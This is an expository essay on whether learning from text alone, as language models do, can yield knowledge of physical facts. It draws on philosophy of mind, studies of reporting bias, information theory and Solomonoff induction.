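# Whether learning from text alone can yield knowledge of physical facts

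## What the question asks

The question is whether a learner that receives only written words could come to know how the physical world behaves. It belongs to epistemology and the philosophy of mind. Philosophers have argued for centuries over how far thought depends on the senses. The narrower question about text became practical when engineers built large language models, computer programs that learn from enormous quantities of writing.

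Suppose a learner has read every physics book ever printed but has never seen a stone, dropped anything or felt a weight. It can state that the distance a dropped stone falls grows with the square of the time, work out that the stone falls four times as far in two seconds as in one, and explain why a feather takes longer. Does it know how stones fall? It would pass a physics exam, which is some evidence that it does. Many people still feel that it lacks something, though they disagree about what.

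A *text-only learner* here is a system whose only input is written symbols produced by others. It has no camera, microphone, sense of touch or measuring instrument. *Sensory access* is input caused directly by the surroundings, rather than through someone's description. A person who learns physics from books is not a text-only learner, even if she never enters a laboratory, because she sees the page and has handled and dropped objects since infancy.

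### Whether reading is itself a sense

One might object that text reaches the learner from outside, so the learner already has a sense, though an unusual one. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) distinguishes three elements of the ordinary idea of sensing: input from the environment, rich experience, such as the look of a colour or the sting of a burn, and a special format of representation, analog or picture-like. Seeing a tomato normally involves all three, but each can be absent: a mental image needs no input, unconscious perception brings no experience, and a digital sensor has no analog format.

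A text-only learner has a sense if sensing requires only input, but arguably has none if sensing requires experience or an analog format. Chalmers adopts a broad working definition on which any one of these features is enough, so text counts. He does this to be fair to his opponents, who say that thought needs senses, because a broad definition makes their claim easier to defend.

Perception begins with a signal, such as light, pressure waves or airborne chemicals, that carries information to a creature equipped to receive it. In *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, Yetman (2025) argues that human writing carries enough information about the world to be such a signal and that recent language models are equipped to receive it, but does not call them perceivers.

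This is partly right, but calling text a sense doesn't remove the difference between text and light. Light bounces off a tomato whether or not anyone has noticed it, while a sentence about the tomato exists only because somebody thought it worth writing. If every writer shares a mistake about tomatoes, the text will contain that mistake, but the light won't be affected. The original question therefore remains, since we would still have to ask how much a creature can know if its only sense delivers other people's reports.

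The definitions above sort inputs by where they come from, regardless of format. Suppose someone types out the brightness of every pixel in a photograph and feeds the numbers to a language model. Chalmers thinks a powerful model could translate between image and text almost trivially, and he tentatively leans towards counting this as a sort of sensing. Under the definitions here, the model has sensory access because the numbers come from a camera rather than from someone's description. A printed table of pendulum timings is harder to classify, since someone used an instrument to produce it. It counts as text because someone also chose which swings to time and which figures to publish, and the reader cannot have another swing timed.

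A language model also reads differently from a person. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Blind Spot for Large Language Models* that ChatGPT does not see the shapes of letters on a screen. Its input is converted into numbers before it begins to form a response.

### Three ways to know that tomatoes are red

A learner could know that ripe tomatoes are red in at least three senses, and much of the argument over learning from text comes from confusing them.

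*Structural knowledge* is knowledge of how things relate to one another, without knowledge of which real things stand in those relations. A learner with structural knowledge of tomatoes can place red next to orange and far from green. It knows that a tomato goes from green to red as it ripens, that a ripe one is closer in color to blood than to grass, and that red surfaces reflect mostly long-wavelength light. People have written all of this down.

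*Reference* is the link between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. Someone who knows what the words refer to knows which fruit "tomato" names and which property of its skin "red" names. A person can have structural knowledge without knowing what the words refer to. For example, they could memorise an encyclopedia in an unknown language and learn which entries go with which, but never find out that some of them were about tomatoes.

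Knowing what it is like to see red is another kind of knowledge. Frank Jackson's fictional scientist Mary learns every physical fact about colour inside a black-and-white room, but she seems to lack this knowledge until she leaves.

A physics book consists mostly of relations between quantities, so structural knowledge is the kind a text-only learner is most likely to gain. Anything more is also hard to test for by asking questions. Trott observes in *Language models and the ineffable* that if words can map a territory, a model could plausibly learn the map without knowing the territory, and the difference would be hard to detect with a verbal test.

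### The old dispute over thought and the senses

The usual slogan for the dependence of thought on the senses is that nothing is in the intellect that was not previously in sense. The words appear in *Question Two* of Thomas Aquinas's disputed questions on truth, as part of an objection he raises against himself, that God has no senses and so could not know created things. Aquinas's own view is milder. In *Whether intellectual knowledge is derived from sensible things?*, an article of the *Summa Theologiae*, he holds that the senses supply images, which the intellect has to make intelligible. Sense knowledge is then "in a way the material cause" of intellectual knowledge, but not the whole cause. He also held, as Chalmers notes, that angels think without senses, so for him the dependence was a fact about humans.

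In *Of Ideas, their Origin, Composition, Connexion, Abstraction, &c.*, the opening part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume argues that every simple idea first arises as a copy of a simple impression, by which he means a sensation, passion or emotion. His evidence is that people born blind or deaf lack the corresponding ideas, and that nobody can form an accurate idea of the taste of a pineapple without tasting one. In a later work he wrote that a blind man can form no notion of colours. His contemporary Thomas Reid took nearly the opposite view in a section heading that the Early Modern Texts edition modernises as "Sight reveals almost nothing that the blind can't comprehend". Hume's claim is most convincing about what colours look like and Reid's about structure, so the two may contradict each other less than they seem to.

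Hume also gave an exception to his own rule. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue except one. If he sees the others arranged from deepest to lightest, he will notice a gap where the missing shade belongs. Hume thought the man could fill the gap from imagination, and granted that this broke the rule, but considered the case too unusual to matter. It has some bearing on text-only learners, though. The man locates the missing shade by its relations to its neighbours, which is structural knowledge, but he imagines it by drawing on blues he has seen. A text-only learner could know where the gap is, but it would have seen no blues from which to imagine the missing shade.

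On the other side, Plato held that we can think about the forms (the timeless patterns that he took particular things to share in) before we have bodies or senses, and Descartes held that the pure intellect thinks independently of the senses. But pure thinking can't reveal what colour tomatoes are, so an intellect without senses would have to learn it from someone else.

### Thinking with no senses at all

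Chalmers defends a modern version of the claim that thought can do without the senses. He rejects what he calls the *sense-thought thesis*, which says that, necessarily, if a being thinks at some time, it was able to sense then or earlier. Critics of language models often rely on something like this thesis, including those who build on Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, the worry that symbols connected only to other symbols mean nothing. Because the thesis is a claim about necessity, a single possible being that thinks but has never been able to sense would refute it. That being need not be human, and Chalmers grants that a person born with no working senses would very likely never come to think.

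He names this possible being a *pure thinker*. It has no senses, bodily ones included, and no mental imagery. Its ancestor is the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence fully grown in empty air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they cannot feel each other, and who would still affirm that he exists. (The floating man is not quite a pure thinker, since he has senses and simply gets nothing from them.)

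We can conceive of a system that has never sensed anything but judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. If we can conceive of something at first sight, it is possible unless some further consideration defeats the inference, so Chalmers looks for such considerations.

The objection Chalmers takes most seriously is that thinking may have a hidden essence. Chemists found that water is H2O, so a clear, drinkable liquid with a different make-up would not be water. Scientists might similarly find that thinking is an underlying state that requires senses. A system without senses would then only be doing something like thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that our concept of thinking is less tied to humans than the objection assumes, that schminking would in many ways be as good as thinking, and that nobody has a convincing candidate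 for the hidden state.

The other possible defeaters are theories about what thoughts are made of. Concept empiricists say that sensory representation partly makes up our concepts. Externalists say that relations to the environment partly make up our thoughts, so nobody can have the concept of water without some link to water. Defenders of the extended, embodied and enactive mind say similar things about tools, the body and motor action. Each theory can be applied to some thoughts, in its weak version, or to all of them, in its strong version. Only the strong versions would rule out a pure thinker, and Chalmers finds the case for them poor. It is hard to see why the concept of two would need the senses, even though the concept of red may well need them.

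Chalmers admits that these replies are quick and far from conclusive. Anyone who distrusts the step from conceivable to possible will reject the argument before reaching the defeaters. Still, the arithmetic case is hard to resist, and he needs only that case to refute a thesis about every possible thought.

Chalmers tries to bring a pure thinker closer to knowing physical facts, such as how stones fall, by adding concepts such as object, property, cause, law and chance, none of which obviously needs the senses. With these, a pure thinker could entertain the hypothesis that there are quantities *q*, *r* and *s* related by a particular law. This hypothesis has the form of a physical law but doesn't name the physical quantities. Chalmers concedes that a pure thinker could not fully possess the concepts red, painful or loud, would not know how to ride a bicycle, and could not think "that one"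 about an object in front of it. It would arguably lack the concepts of Barack Obama and of water, except under descriptions. His concession about space probably matters most for physics. He suspects that part of our concept of space comes from perceiving it, so a pure thinker would have space only as mathematics describes it. He concludes that pure thinkers would be largely "structuralist" thinkers outside the mental realm.

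Having a thought is also not enough to know that it is true. A pure thinker could consider one law in which distance grows with the square of the time and another in which it grows with the cube. It would have very little basis for choosing between them if it received no input except, perhaps, awareness of its own thoughts.

Chalmers calls a pure thinker that can also understand and produce language a *pure thinker/talker*. It could accept scientific laws on testimony, as most people do, or it could treat the patterns in its input as data and look for the theory of the world that best explains them. It could also learn the words "Obama" and "water" from people who already use them. It would still have only a partial grasp of red, and arguably of space. Chalmers leaves open whether testimony gives knowledge to a hearer that can never check any of it against the world; the answer depends on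 one's theory of testimony.

### Language models as imperfect examples

Language models are the closest thing to text-only learners that anyone has built. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains how they learn. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. After "a ripe tomato is", it might give one half to "red" and one eighth to "soft". Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, which here is 1 bit for "red" and 3 bits for "soft". An algorithm then adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over a body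 of text that often runs to trillions of words. No step in this process is designed to teach the network about tomatoes, so if information about them ends up in the connections, it is there because it helped with prediction.

Millière and Buckner say that concluding that a system trained only on text can only know about words commits the "redescription fallacy", which mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. They also report a more careful argument from Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argue that a language model's evidence consists of facts about the word "bananas", such as how probable it is in a given place, and that these are bad reasons for believing anything about bananas. A system that drew conclusions about bananas from them would be irrational in a way that, on their view, no thinker can be. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb,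 Kemp and Trager (2026) reply that this argument fails, and that it does not rule out models thinking purely by association, without being rational.

That answer may explain how a learner could think about physical things, but it does little to show how it could know facts about them, since knowledge seems to need evidence. A better reply is that facts about marks often support conclusions about things. Astronomers infer stars from dots on a photographic plate, and the inference is good because they understand how the dots got there. Word statistics could support conclusions about bananas in the same way if the learner understood, or could work out, how people come to write what they do.

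Many current models are *multimodal*, meaning that engineers train them on images, and often sound, as well as text. This makes them poor tests of what can be learned from text alone. When a multimodal model states that ripe tomatoes are red, it may have learned this from sentences or from photographs, and its answer does not show which. Chalmers reports that the text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored about equally on standardised tests such as law school exams. This is some evidence that images add little on written questions. But law exams test little physical knowledge, and he suggests that the small gains from images may reflect facts missing from the training text.

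Even a model that has never processed an image typically learns from more than text. After the first stage of training, developers have people rank the model's answers and then adjust it towards the ones they prefer. These people can see, and they will mark down the answer that ripe tomatoes are blue. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Coelho Mollo and Millière that this step can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world, because it selects for factual accuracy. The argument also holds that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If this argument is right, the cleanest test is a model that has learned from text alone and has not yet had its answers ranked. Researchers can build such models, but the ones they study are often much smaller than the leading systems, and a small model's failure may be due to its size as much as to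 its lack of senses.

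## How physical facts get into text, and what is lost

Someone who watches a stone fall forms a belief about it and may later write that belief down. A text-only learner gets only the writing, so the stone can affect the learner only through a person. Information can be lost or changed at each step. The observer may miss part of the fall, misjudge the height, or decide that the fall isn't worth mentioning.

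Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, describe this chain in terms of probability. The world is in some state *s*, which makes some texts *x* more likely than others, and the learner has to work back from *x* to *s*. Their example is the sentence "He dropped the glass, and it shattered," which they read as a change from an intact glass in someone's hand to a broken glass on the floor, with a release in between. The sentence doesn't mention a floor, so a reader who supplies one must have learned from other sentences where dropped glasses usually end up.

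### Four ways physics gets into writing

Physical facts get into text most directly when someone states them. The sentence "A dropped stone gains about 9.8 metres per second of speed every second" gives the learner a law, if the learner has some reason to believe it. But people also write false sentences. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) describes Knext, a program that extracts general claims about the world from large collections of text. Knext extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. Such a mistake can come from a fantastical book, or from the program misreading a sentence that denies the claim.

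People also publish measurements. A tide table or a ship's weather log can contain a pattern that its author never noticed, and a reader can find it by doing arithmetic on the numbers.

Physics also affects which words people put together. They write about pouring coffee into cups but hardly ever into forks, so the nouns that follow "poured into" are mostly names of things that hold liquid. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, give several inferences of this kind. If something shattered on the floor, it was probably rigid, and if I can walk inside my house, it is bigger than I am. Nobody would bother to write down the conclusion about the house, but many ordinary sentences depend on it. Models do not draw such conclusions automatically from patterns in text, and the language models tested in the paper were good at matching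 objects with actions but much worse at matching actions with properties.

Finally, agreement between separate reports is evidence that they are right, but much weaker evidence if the writers copied one another. Suppose a question has two possible answers, which seem equally likely at the start, and each writer independently gets it right three times out of four. Each report in favour of an answer multiplies the odds on that answer by three, so five agreeing reports make the odds 243 to 1. If four of the writers copied the fifth, the odds are only 3 to 1. Repetition alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a claim is true. Gordon and Van Durme report that people who judged Knext's output preferred claims it had found at least twice to claims it had found once, but that further repetitions made little difference.

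Agreement is more persuasive when the reports are about different things. Suppose a clockmaker writes that a pendulum one metre long takes about 2.007 seconds to swing out and back. The textbook formula for small swings gives the acceleration due to gravity as 4π² times the length, divided by the square of that time, which comes to 9.8 metres per second per second. People who drop stones and time them get the same number. Someone who invented the figures for stones would have to invent matching pendulum timings, and then matching figures for cannonballs and satellites. An error can still survive if every writer shares it and nobody has measured anything else that depends on it.

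### A law in a table of numbers

Suppose a reader who has never seen anything fall finds a table in a book showing how far an object has fallen after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. The first two columns below are from the book. The reader works out the other two by subtraction, taking the distance at the start to be zero.

| Time (seconds) | Distance fallen (metres) | Distance covered during this second | Increase on the second before |
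|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | |
| 2 | 19.6 | 14.7 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 44.1 | 24.5 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 78.4 | 34.3 | 9.8 |

The third column is the average speed during each second, and the fourth is how much that speed rises from one second to the next. These increases, called second differences, are all 9.8. The object speeds up by the same amount every second, which is what "uniform acceleration" means.

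The reader can now find the formula. If the distance is some number *k* times the square of the time *t*, then the distance covered between time *t* − 1 and time *t* is *kt*² − *k*(*t* − 1)², which simplifies to *k*(2*t* − 1). This grows by 2*k* every second. In the table it grows by 9.8, so *k* is 4.9 and the distance is 4.9*t*². This formula gives all four rows. It also predicts a distance that is not in the table, 122.5 metres after 5 seconds, which the reader could check by dropping an object from a tall enough cliff (air resistance would make the true figure a little smaller).

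The reader has gained structural knowledge. The number 9.8 depends on the units and would be about 32 in feet, but the distances would have the ratio 1 to 4 to 9 to 16 in any units. Without the column headings, the reader would still have the ratio but could not tell whether the numbers described falling or someone's savings. With the headings, it can connect the numbers to the word "falling", but it knows only as much about falling as it can learn from the rest of its text.

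Real tables contain measurement errors, and taking differences magnifies them. If each distance could be wrong by 0.1 metres, a second difference could be wrong by 0.4 metres, so the reader would want many more rows. Even exact distances would fit more than one law. A stone that sped up and slowed down within every second, exactly in time with the clock, could produce the same four distances. The reader ignores this possibility because it is needlessly complicated, but doing so requires some reason to prefer simple laws.

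### The most that a reader can get out of a text

The *data processing inequality*, a theorem from information theory, limits what any learner can get from text. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another.

Suppose the temperature of a lake is equally likely to be any of eight values. Learning the exact value gives 3 bits of information, since it takes three yes-or-no questions to pick out one of eight. A visitor writes "warm" if the temperature is one of the upper four values and "cold" otherwise, so her word carries 1 bit. A reader who has only the word "warm" can't tell which of the four warm temperatures it was.

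The general statement goes as follows. Let *W* be the world, *T* the text and *L* whatever the learner ends up with, and suppose that *L* depends on *W* only through *T*. Then

I(*W*; *L*) ≤ I(*W*; *T*),

where I(*W*; *L*) is the mutual information between the world and the learner. The proof is short. We can divide up the information that the text and the learner together carry about the world in two ways:

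I(*W*; *T*) + I(*W*; *L* | *T*) = I(*W*; *L*) + I(*W*; *T* | *L*).

The upright bar means "given". The second term on the left is zero, because once we know the text, the learner gives us no more information about the world. The last term on the right can't be negative. So the text must contain at least as much information about the world as the learner does.

The text-only condition is easy to break in practice. If engineers build assumptions about space or solid objects into a learner, or if sighted people correct its answers, the learner gets information from outside the text and can end up with more information than its text contained.

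If no sentence depends on a physical fact, even indirectly, no reader can learn that fact from text, however intelligent. But a text-only learner doesn't necessarily know less about the world than someone who can see, because text also records what people discovered with instruments, including facts that no human sense could detect. Nobody can see radio waves or feel the mass of an electron, for example. A text-only learner could also know the distance to the Sun, which nobody would learn by looking up.

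The theorem also doesn't limit the learner to what the writers noticed. The figure of 9.8 was implicit in the free-fall table before anyone did the subtraction. In the technical sense, the subtraction adds no information about stones but makes the existing information usable. Finding a law that no one has ever stated may be much harder, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

The theorem also applies to sight. A sighted person can't learn more by looking than her optic nerves carry. Sight and text both lose most of the information about what happens in the world, so the useful question is what each one loses.

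### What people don't bother to write

Writers leave out much of what everybody already knows and tend to record the unusual. Because of this *reporting bias*, how often something appears in text differs from how often it happens.

Gordon and Van Durme compared how often things are mentioned in text with how often they occur, using Google's counts of word sequences in about a trillion words of web text. Almost everyone has eyes and a spleen, but phrases such as "my eyes" were about 390 times as common as phrases such as "my spleen". "Murdered" appeared about four times as often as "breathed", and "inhaled" nearly six times as often as "exhaled", although people who inhale generally go on to exhale. Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006.

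They give two main reasons why text is not a fair sample of the world. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as their hearers need and no more. We mention a pencil's color if it is blue but not if it is yellow, and we don't add that a suicide bomber died. The other is that people write about what interests them. A report on a forest fire will give the number of houses destroyed, even if the number is no surprise, but leave out the number of chipmunks killed. A learner that treats its text as a fair sample can draw badly wrong conclusions. Cyc, a hand-built database of common knowledge, made a similar mistake when it concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it contained from that period was.

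Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, made a more careful measurement for colour. They asked online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours, and excluded anyone who didn't rate spinach as more than half green. They then counted how often each colour word came before each object's name in Google's digitised books. "Green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana". On average, writers named a colour in 5.6% of mentions of objects that have one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. The colour writers mentioned most matched the one workers rated most typical for only 43.9% of the objects with one typical colour.

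Books can still contain the information despite this bias, because a reader who knows the bias can correct for it. Suppose there are 900 yellow bananas and 100 green ones, and writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow bananas and 10% of the green ones. The text will mention nine yellow bananas and ten green ones. A reader who knew those percentages could work back to 900 and 100, but one who had only the counts couldn't tell whether green bananas were common or just more likely to be mentioned. That reader would have to look for other clues, such as "still green" or "as yellow as a banana".

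Text as a whole seems to carry more information about colour than counts of neighbouring words do. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that the largest language models they tested, which had learned from text, got over 80% of the one-colour objects right. Those models were trained on different text from the books that Google counted, and it may have included longer passages that state the usual colour outright.

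Obvious facts often get into text indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme point to sentences such as "Both my legs hurt", which presupposes that the speaker has two legs. Someone who writes "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" uses "but" because dropped glasses usually do break. A reader who understood why people remark on exceptions could learn the rule from them.

The gap is probably widest for the physics that people learn before they can talk, such as that solid objects keep their shape, that nothing is in two places at once, and that you can't grab something out of reach. People do write these facts down, though perhaps rarely compared with how often they rely on them. Gordon and Van Durme give them as examples of knowledge that nobody states in text, but psychologists who study infants have written about them at length. A learner that makes good use of rare sentences would be much less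 affected by this rarity than one that goes by frequency.

Giving the learner pictures doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines the captions people write for photographs that are used to train multimodal models. Caption writers regularly leave out certain kinds of information, and the models do poorly on reasoning that needs it. The writers included more of it when researchers gave them different instructions, which suggests that they could see it all along.

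### Strong on relations, weak on quantities

Alaswad and colleagues call text a "lossy projection" of the states of the world. Many different states can lead someone to write the same sentence, so a learner can't always infer which state produced it, and they think more text may not fully solve this problem. They propose that several kinds of information get lost. Exact speeds, distances and forces are rare in ordinary prose. Simultaneous events are hard to describe because words come one after another. Text conveys what an experience is like only through someone's report of it. However, they hold that language reliably conveys causes, the order of events, and what people intend. They expect a model of the world built from text to be good at abstract relations and poor at fine quantities.

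This list is based on reasoning about language rather than measurement, but the sentence about the broken glass supports it. That sentence gives the cause, the effect and their order, and leaves out the height of the drop, the thickness of the glass, the floor material and where the pieces went.

Text is weak on the quantities involved in particular everyday events, because nobody measured them. But it can be very precise about general quantities that someone has measured, and most of physics is about those. Engineering handbooks give the densities of metals to several digits, and the free-fall table gives distances to a tenth of a metre.

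Sometimes a description in words also loses nothing that matters. Alaswad and colleagues invented a game in which two players take turns to double or halve the numbers in a short row, and they wrote out its rules in English. A language model turned the rules into a working simulator, so the description contained everything needed to work out how the game would unfold. Yet when three language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both old by 2026), played the game move by move, they won only about 11% of the time against a program that had practised in the simulator. They lost track of the running total and the length of the row. A text-only learner's poor performance therefore doesn't show that its text lacked the information.

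### Counting the bytes

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text doesn't contain enough information for a learner to build a model of the physical world. His best-known argument compares the data a language model is trained on with the data a child sees. He gave versions of it at Harvard (LeCun 2024, *Objective-Driven AI*) and at New York University (LeCun 2025, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*).

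| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a model reads | 1 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total bytes a model reads | 2 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Hours a child is awake by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres, both eyes | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second in each fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Total bytes a child sees | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

In the earlier version, the child has seen about fifty times as much data as the model, but in the later one only about a fifth more. Models were trained on more text by then, but most of the change came from LeCun cutting his estimate of how much data a nerve fibre carries to a tenth of its earlier value. By July 2026 he put both totals at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). With the totals about equal, the argument has to rest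 on what the bytes contain rather than on how many there are.

The usual reply is that a byte of video contains much less information than a byte of text. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman suggests to LeCun that language is already highly compressed. Consecutive frames of video, by contrast, are nearly identical, and most of a white wall is the same white. The visual system also discards most of what reaches the eye. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity, gives rough figures of 10¹⁰ bits per second arriving at the retina, 10⁶ leaving it and 10⁴ reaching the main input layer of the visual cortex. At 10⁴ bits per second, 16,000 hours of seeing comes to about 7 × 10¹⁰ bytes, around a thousandth of what LeCun's 2025 model reads. That comparison favours text, because text can be compressed too, though much less than video. Whether vision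 or text supplies more data therefore depends on where along the visual pathway one counts.

LeCun accepts that video is redundant but thinks this supports his argument, because self-supervised learning needs redundancy, according to Le's notes in *Model Distillation* (2025). In self-supervised learning, a system hides part of its data from itself and tries to predict it from the rest. This works only if the parts are related. Each frame in a video of a falling ball is partly predictable from the frames before it, and a system that learns to predict them has to pick up something about how balls fall.

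He is right, but text is redundant too, which is why a model can learn anything by predicting the next word. His answer also makes the byte totals matter less. A child who has dropped toys for four years knows that they fall and roughly when they will land, but doesn't know that the distance grows with the square of the time. The four rows of the free-fall table take up fewer than fifty bytes and are enough to suggest this. But a second of video of honey landing on toast contains details of how it folds and spreads that no cookbook has described. How much a source can teach about a physical fact depends on how much of it bears on that fact, which a count of all its bytes doesn't measure. Children born blind receive none of the data that LeCun counts, but they still learn through touch and hearing that dropped things fall.

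## What Solomonoff induction would do with a library

The reader of the free-fall table needed a reason to reject the idea that the stone speeds up and slows down in time with the clock. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical study of program length, proposed a method of prediction that provides one. *Solomonoff induction* considers every rule a computer could follow and gives more weight to rules that take fewer bits to write down.

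No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, but it is still a useful standard for text-only learners because it never fails for lack of memory, time or cleverness. If it couldn't learn some physical fact from a library, a bigger computer would be unlikely to help.

### A weighted vote among programs

The method needs a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program any other computer can run. The machine reads a program as a string of 0s and 1s and prints another such string. The data must be in this form too, and English text usually takes eight binary digits per character.

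Now imagine running every possible program and keeping those whose output begins with the data. It doesn't matter whether a program ever stops. Each program we keep gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024, and every extra bit halves the weight. The total weight of the programs that begin by printing a string *x* is the *universal prior* of *x*:

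M(*x*) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾

Here *p* runs over the programs whose output begins with *x*, and *l*(*p*) is the length of *p*. Adding useless bits to the end of a program doesn't make it a new one. The weight of a program is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so M(*x*) is the probability that the machine's output begins with *x* when its input is random bits.

After the data *x*, the probability that the next symbol is a 0 is M(*x*0)/M(*x*). This is the share of the weight of programs that print *x* that belongs to those that print a 0 next. Suppose the data is 010101 and only three programs begin by printing it. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, a 13-bit program prints 01 three times and then only 1s, and a 14-bit program prints 01 three times and then only 0s. Their weights are in the ratio 16 to 2 to 1. The 10-bit and 14-bit programs both print a 0 next, so its probability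 is 17/19, or about 89%. If the next symbol is a 0, the 13-bit program is eliminated and the repeating program has 16/17 of the remaining weight.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that the preference for short programs comes from counting, not simply from assuming that the world is simple. If we treat all 100-bit strings as equally likely programs, 2⁹⁰ of them begin with the 10-bit program, because the other 90 bits can be anything. Only 2⁸⁷ begin with the 13-bit program, an eighth as many.

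But this assumes that programs are the right things to count. Someone who treated all strings of *data* as equally likely would never learn anything, because the next symbol would always be as likely to be a 0 as a 1. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter replies that assuming the world has some structure is about as safe as assuming that logic is good for reasoning about it.

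### How wrong it can be

Suppose the data comes from a source μ, which may follow a fixed rule or involve chance. The source must be *computable*, meaning that some program can calculate the probability of each next symbol. The length in bits of the shortest such program is the source's *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(μ). A coin whose bias changes every day according to a long secret list has a much higher complexity than a fair coin.

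Solomonoff published his first bound on the method's errors fourteen years after the theory itself, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. Let *m*₁ be the probability that M gives to a 0 at the first step and *u*₁ the true probability according to the source, and so on for later steps. For binary data,

E[(*m*₁ − *u*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *u*₂)² + (*m*₃ − *u*₃)² + …] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ),

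where E means the average over all the data that the source might produce. The factor ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35. (Strictly, we have to rescale M so that its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to one, and allow for a constant that depends on the machine.)

The proof has two steps. First, a program for μ is among the programs in the vote, with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so M gives any string at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that μ gives it. Under the logarithmic penalty used to train language models, M's total penalty is therefore at most K(μ) bits more than that of μ, the true source, however long the data is. Second, predicting *m* when the truth is *u* adds, on average, at least (2 / ln 2)(*m* − *u*)² bits to the penalty. Since the extra bits total at most K(μ), the expected sum of the squared errors is at most (ln 2 / 2) K(μ).

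For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, M's squared errors add up to at most 347 over an endless stream of data. Each prediction that is wrong by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so on average M makes at most about 35,000 such predictions. After that, M is almost as good as a predictor that knows the source.

Unlike some simpler methods, M can also assign high probability to laws that have no exceptions. The *Treatise* describes a method that, after 1,000 ravens out of a million have been seen and all were black, gives only a 0.1% chance that the whole million are black. M gives the rule "every raven is black" some weight from the start because the rule is short. If more ravens are seen and none is another colour, the probability M assigns to the rule approaches 1. The same holds for a rule that every unsupported stone falls.

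However, the theorem only covers predicting the next symbol. M can predict well without identifying the true source, while its weight is still spread over programs that describe quite different worlds. If two programs print the same text forever, no further text can change the ratio of their weights. The theorem also doesn't limit when the errors occur. A source could repeat a simple pattern for a billion symbols and then switch to a complicated one, and most of the errors would come after the switch.

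### Three programs that print a library

Suppose the data is now a library of ten million books with a million characters each, or 10¹³ characters. Programs could produce this text in very different ways.

One program could contain the rules of grammar, tables of which words tend to follow which, and a long list of facts that people mention, with no account of why they are true. Another could contain a compact model of everyday physics and a model of what writers notice, believe and bother to say. A third could simulate the universe from its beginning until people evolve and write books, and then print the books.

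We can compare them by adding up bits, as Hutter does for theories in physics. For each program, we add its length to the number of bits needed to pick out the actual text from everything the program allows. If the program gives the text a probability *P*, that number is log₂(1/*P*). The numbers below are invented for illustration, except the bit counts for the simulation's laws and part of its pointer, which come from Hutter's guesses.

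| Billions of bits | Word statistics and stored facts | Physics and a model of writers | Simulated universe and a pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rules | 100 | 100 | 0.0002 |
| Initial conditions | 0 | 0 | 0.00001 |
| Finding and reading the text | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Facts about particular places, people and events | 900 | 500 | 500 |
| Wording that stays unpredictable | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,450 |
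| Total | 11,000 | 10,100 | 9,950 |

Most of the bits in every column encode wording. Even someone who knew all of physics and history could not predict an author's exact words.

The program with physics and writers uses 900 billion fewer bits than the word-statistics program, partly because it can derive some facts instead of storing them and partly because it better predicts what people will say. Given the library, M therefore assigns it 2 to the power of 900 billion times the weight of the word-statistics program. Even if the difference in bits were a million times smaller, the word-statistics program's weight would still be negligible by comparison.

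#### Initial conditions and chance

The last column is surprising because the laws needed to simulate the universe take up very little space. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 characters, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. The table uses the larger figure, or 160,000 bits. M weights programs only by their length, not their running time, so it doesn't matter that nobody could ever run this one.

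The initial conditions take few bits to describe only if the universe began in a simple state. The table allows 10,000 bits for them. If the program had to list the position of every particle, the list would be far longer than the library, and Solomonoff induction would give far more weight to a program that simply stored the text.

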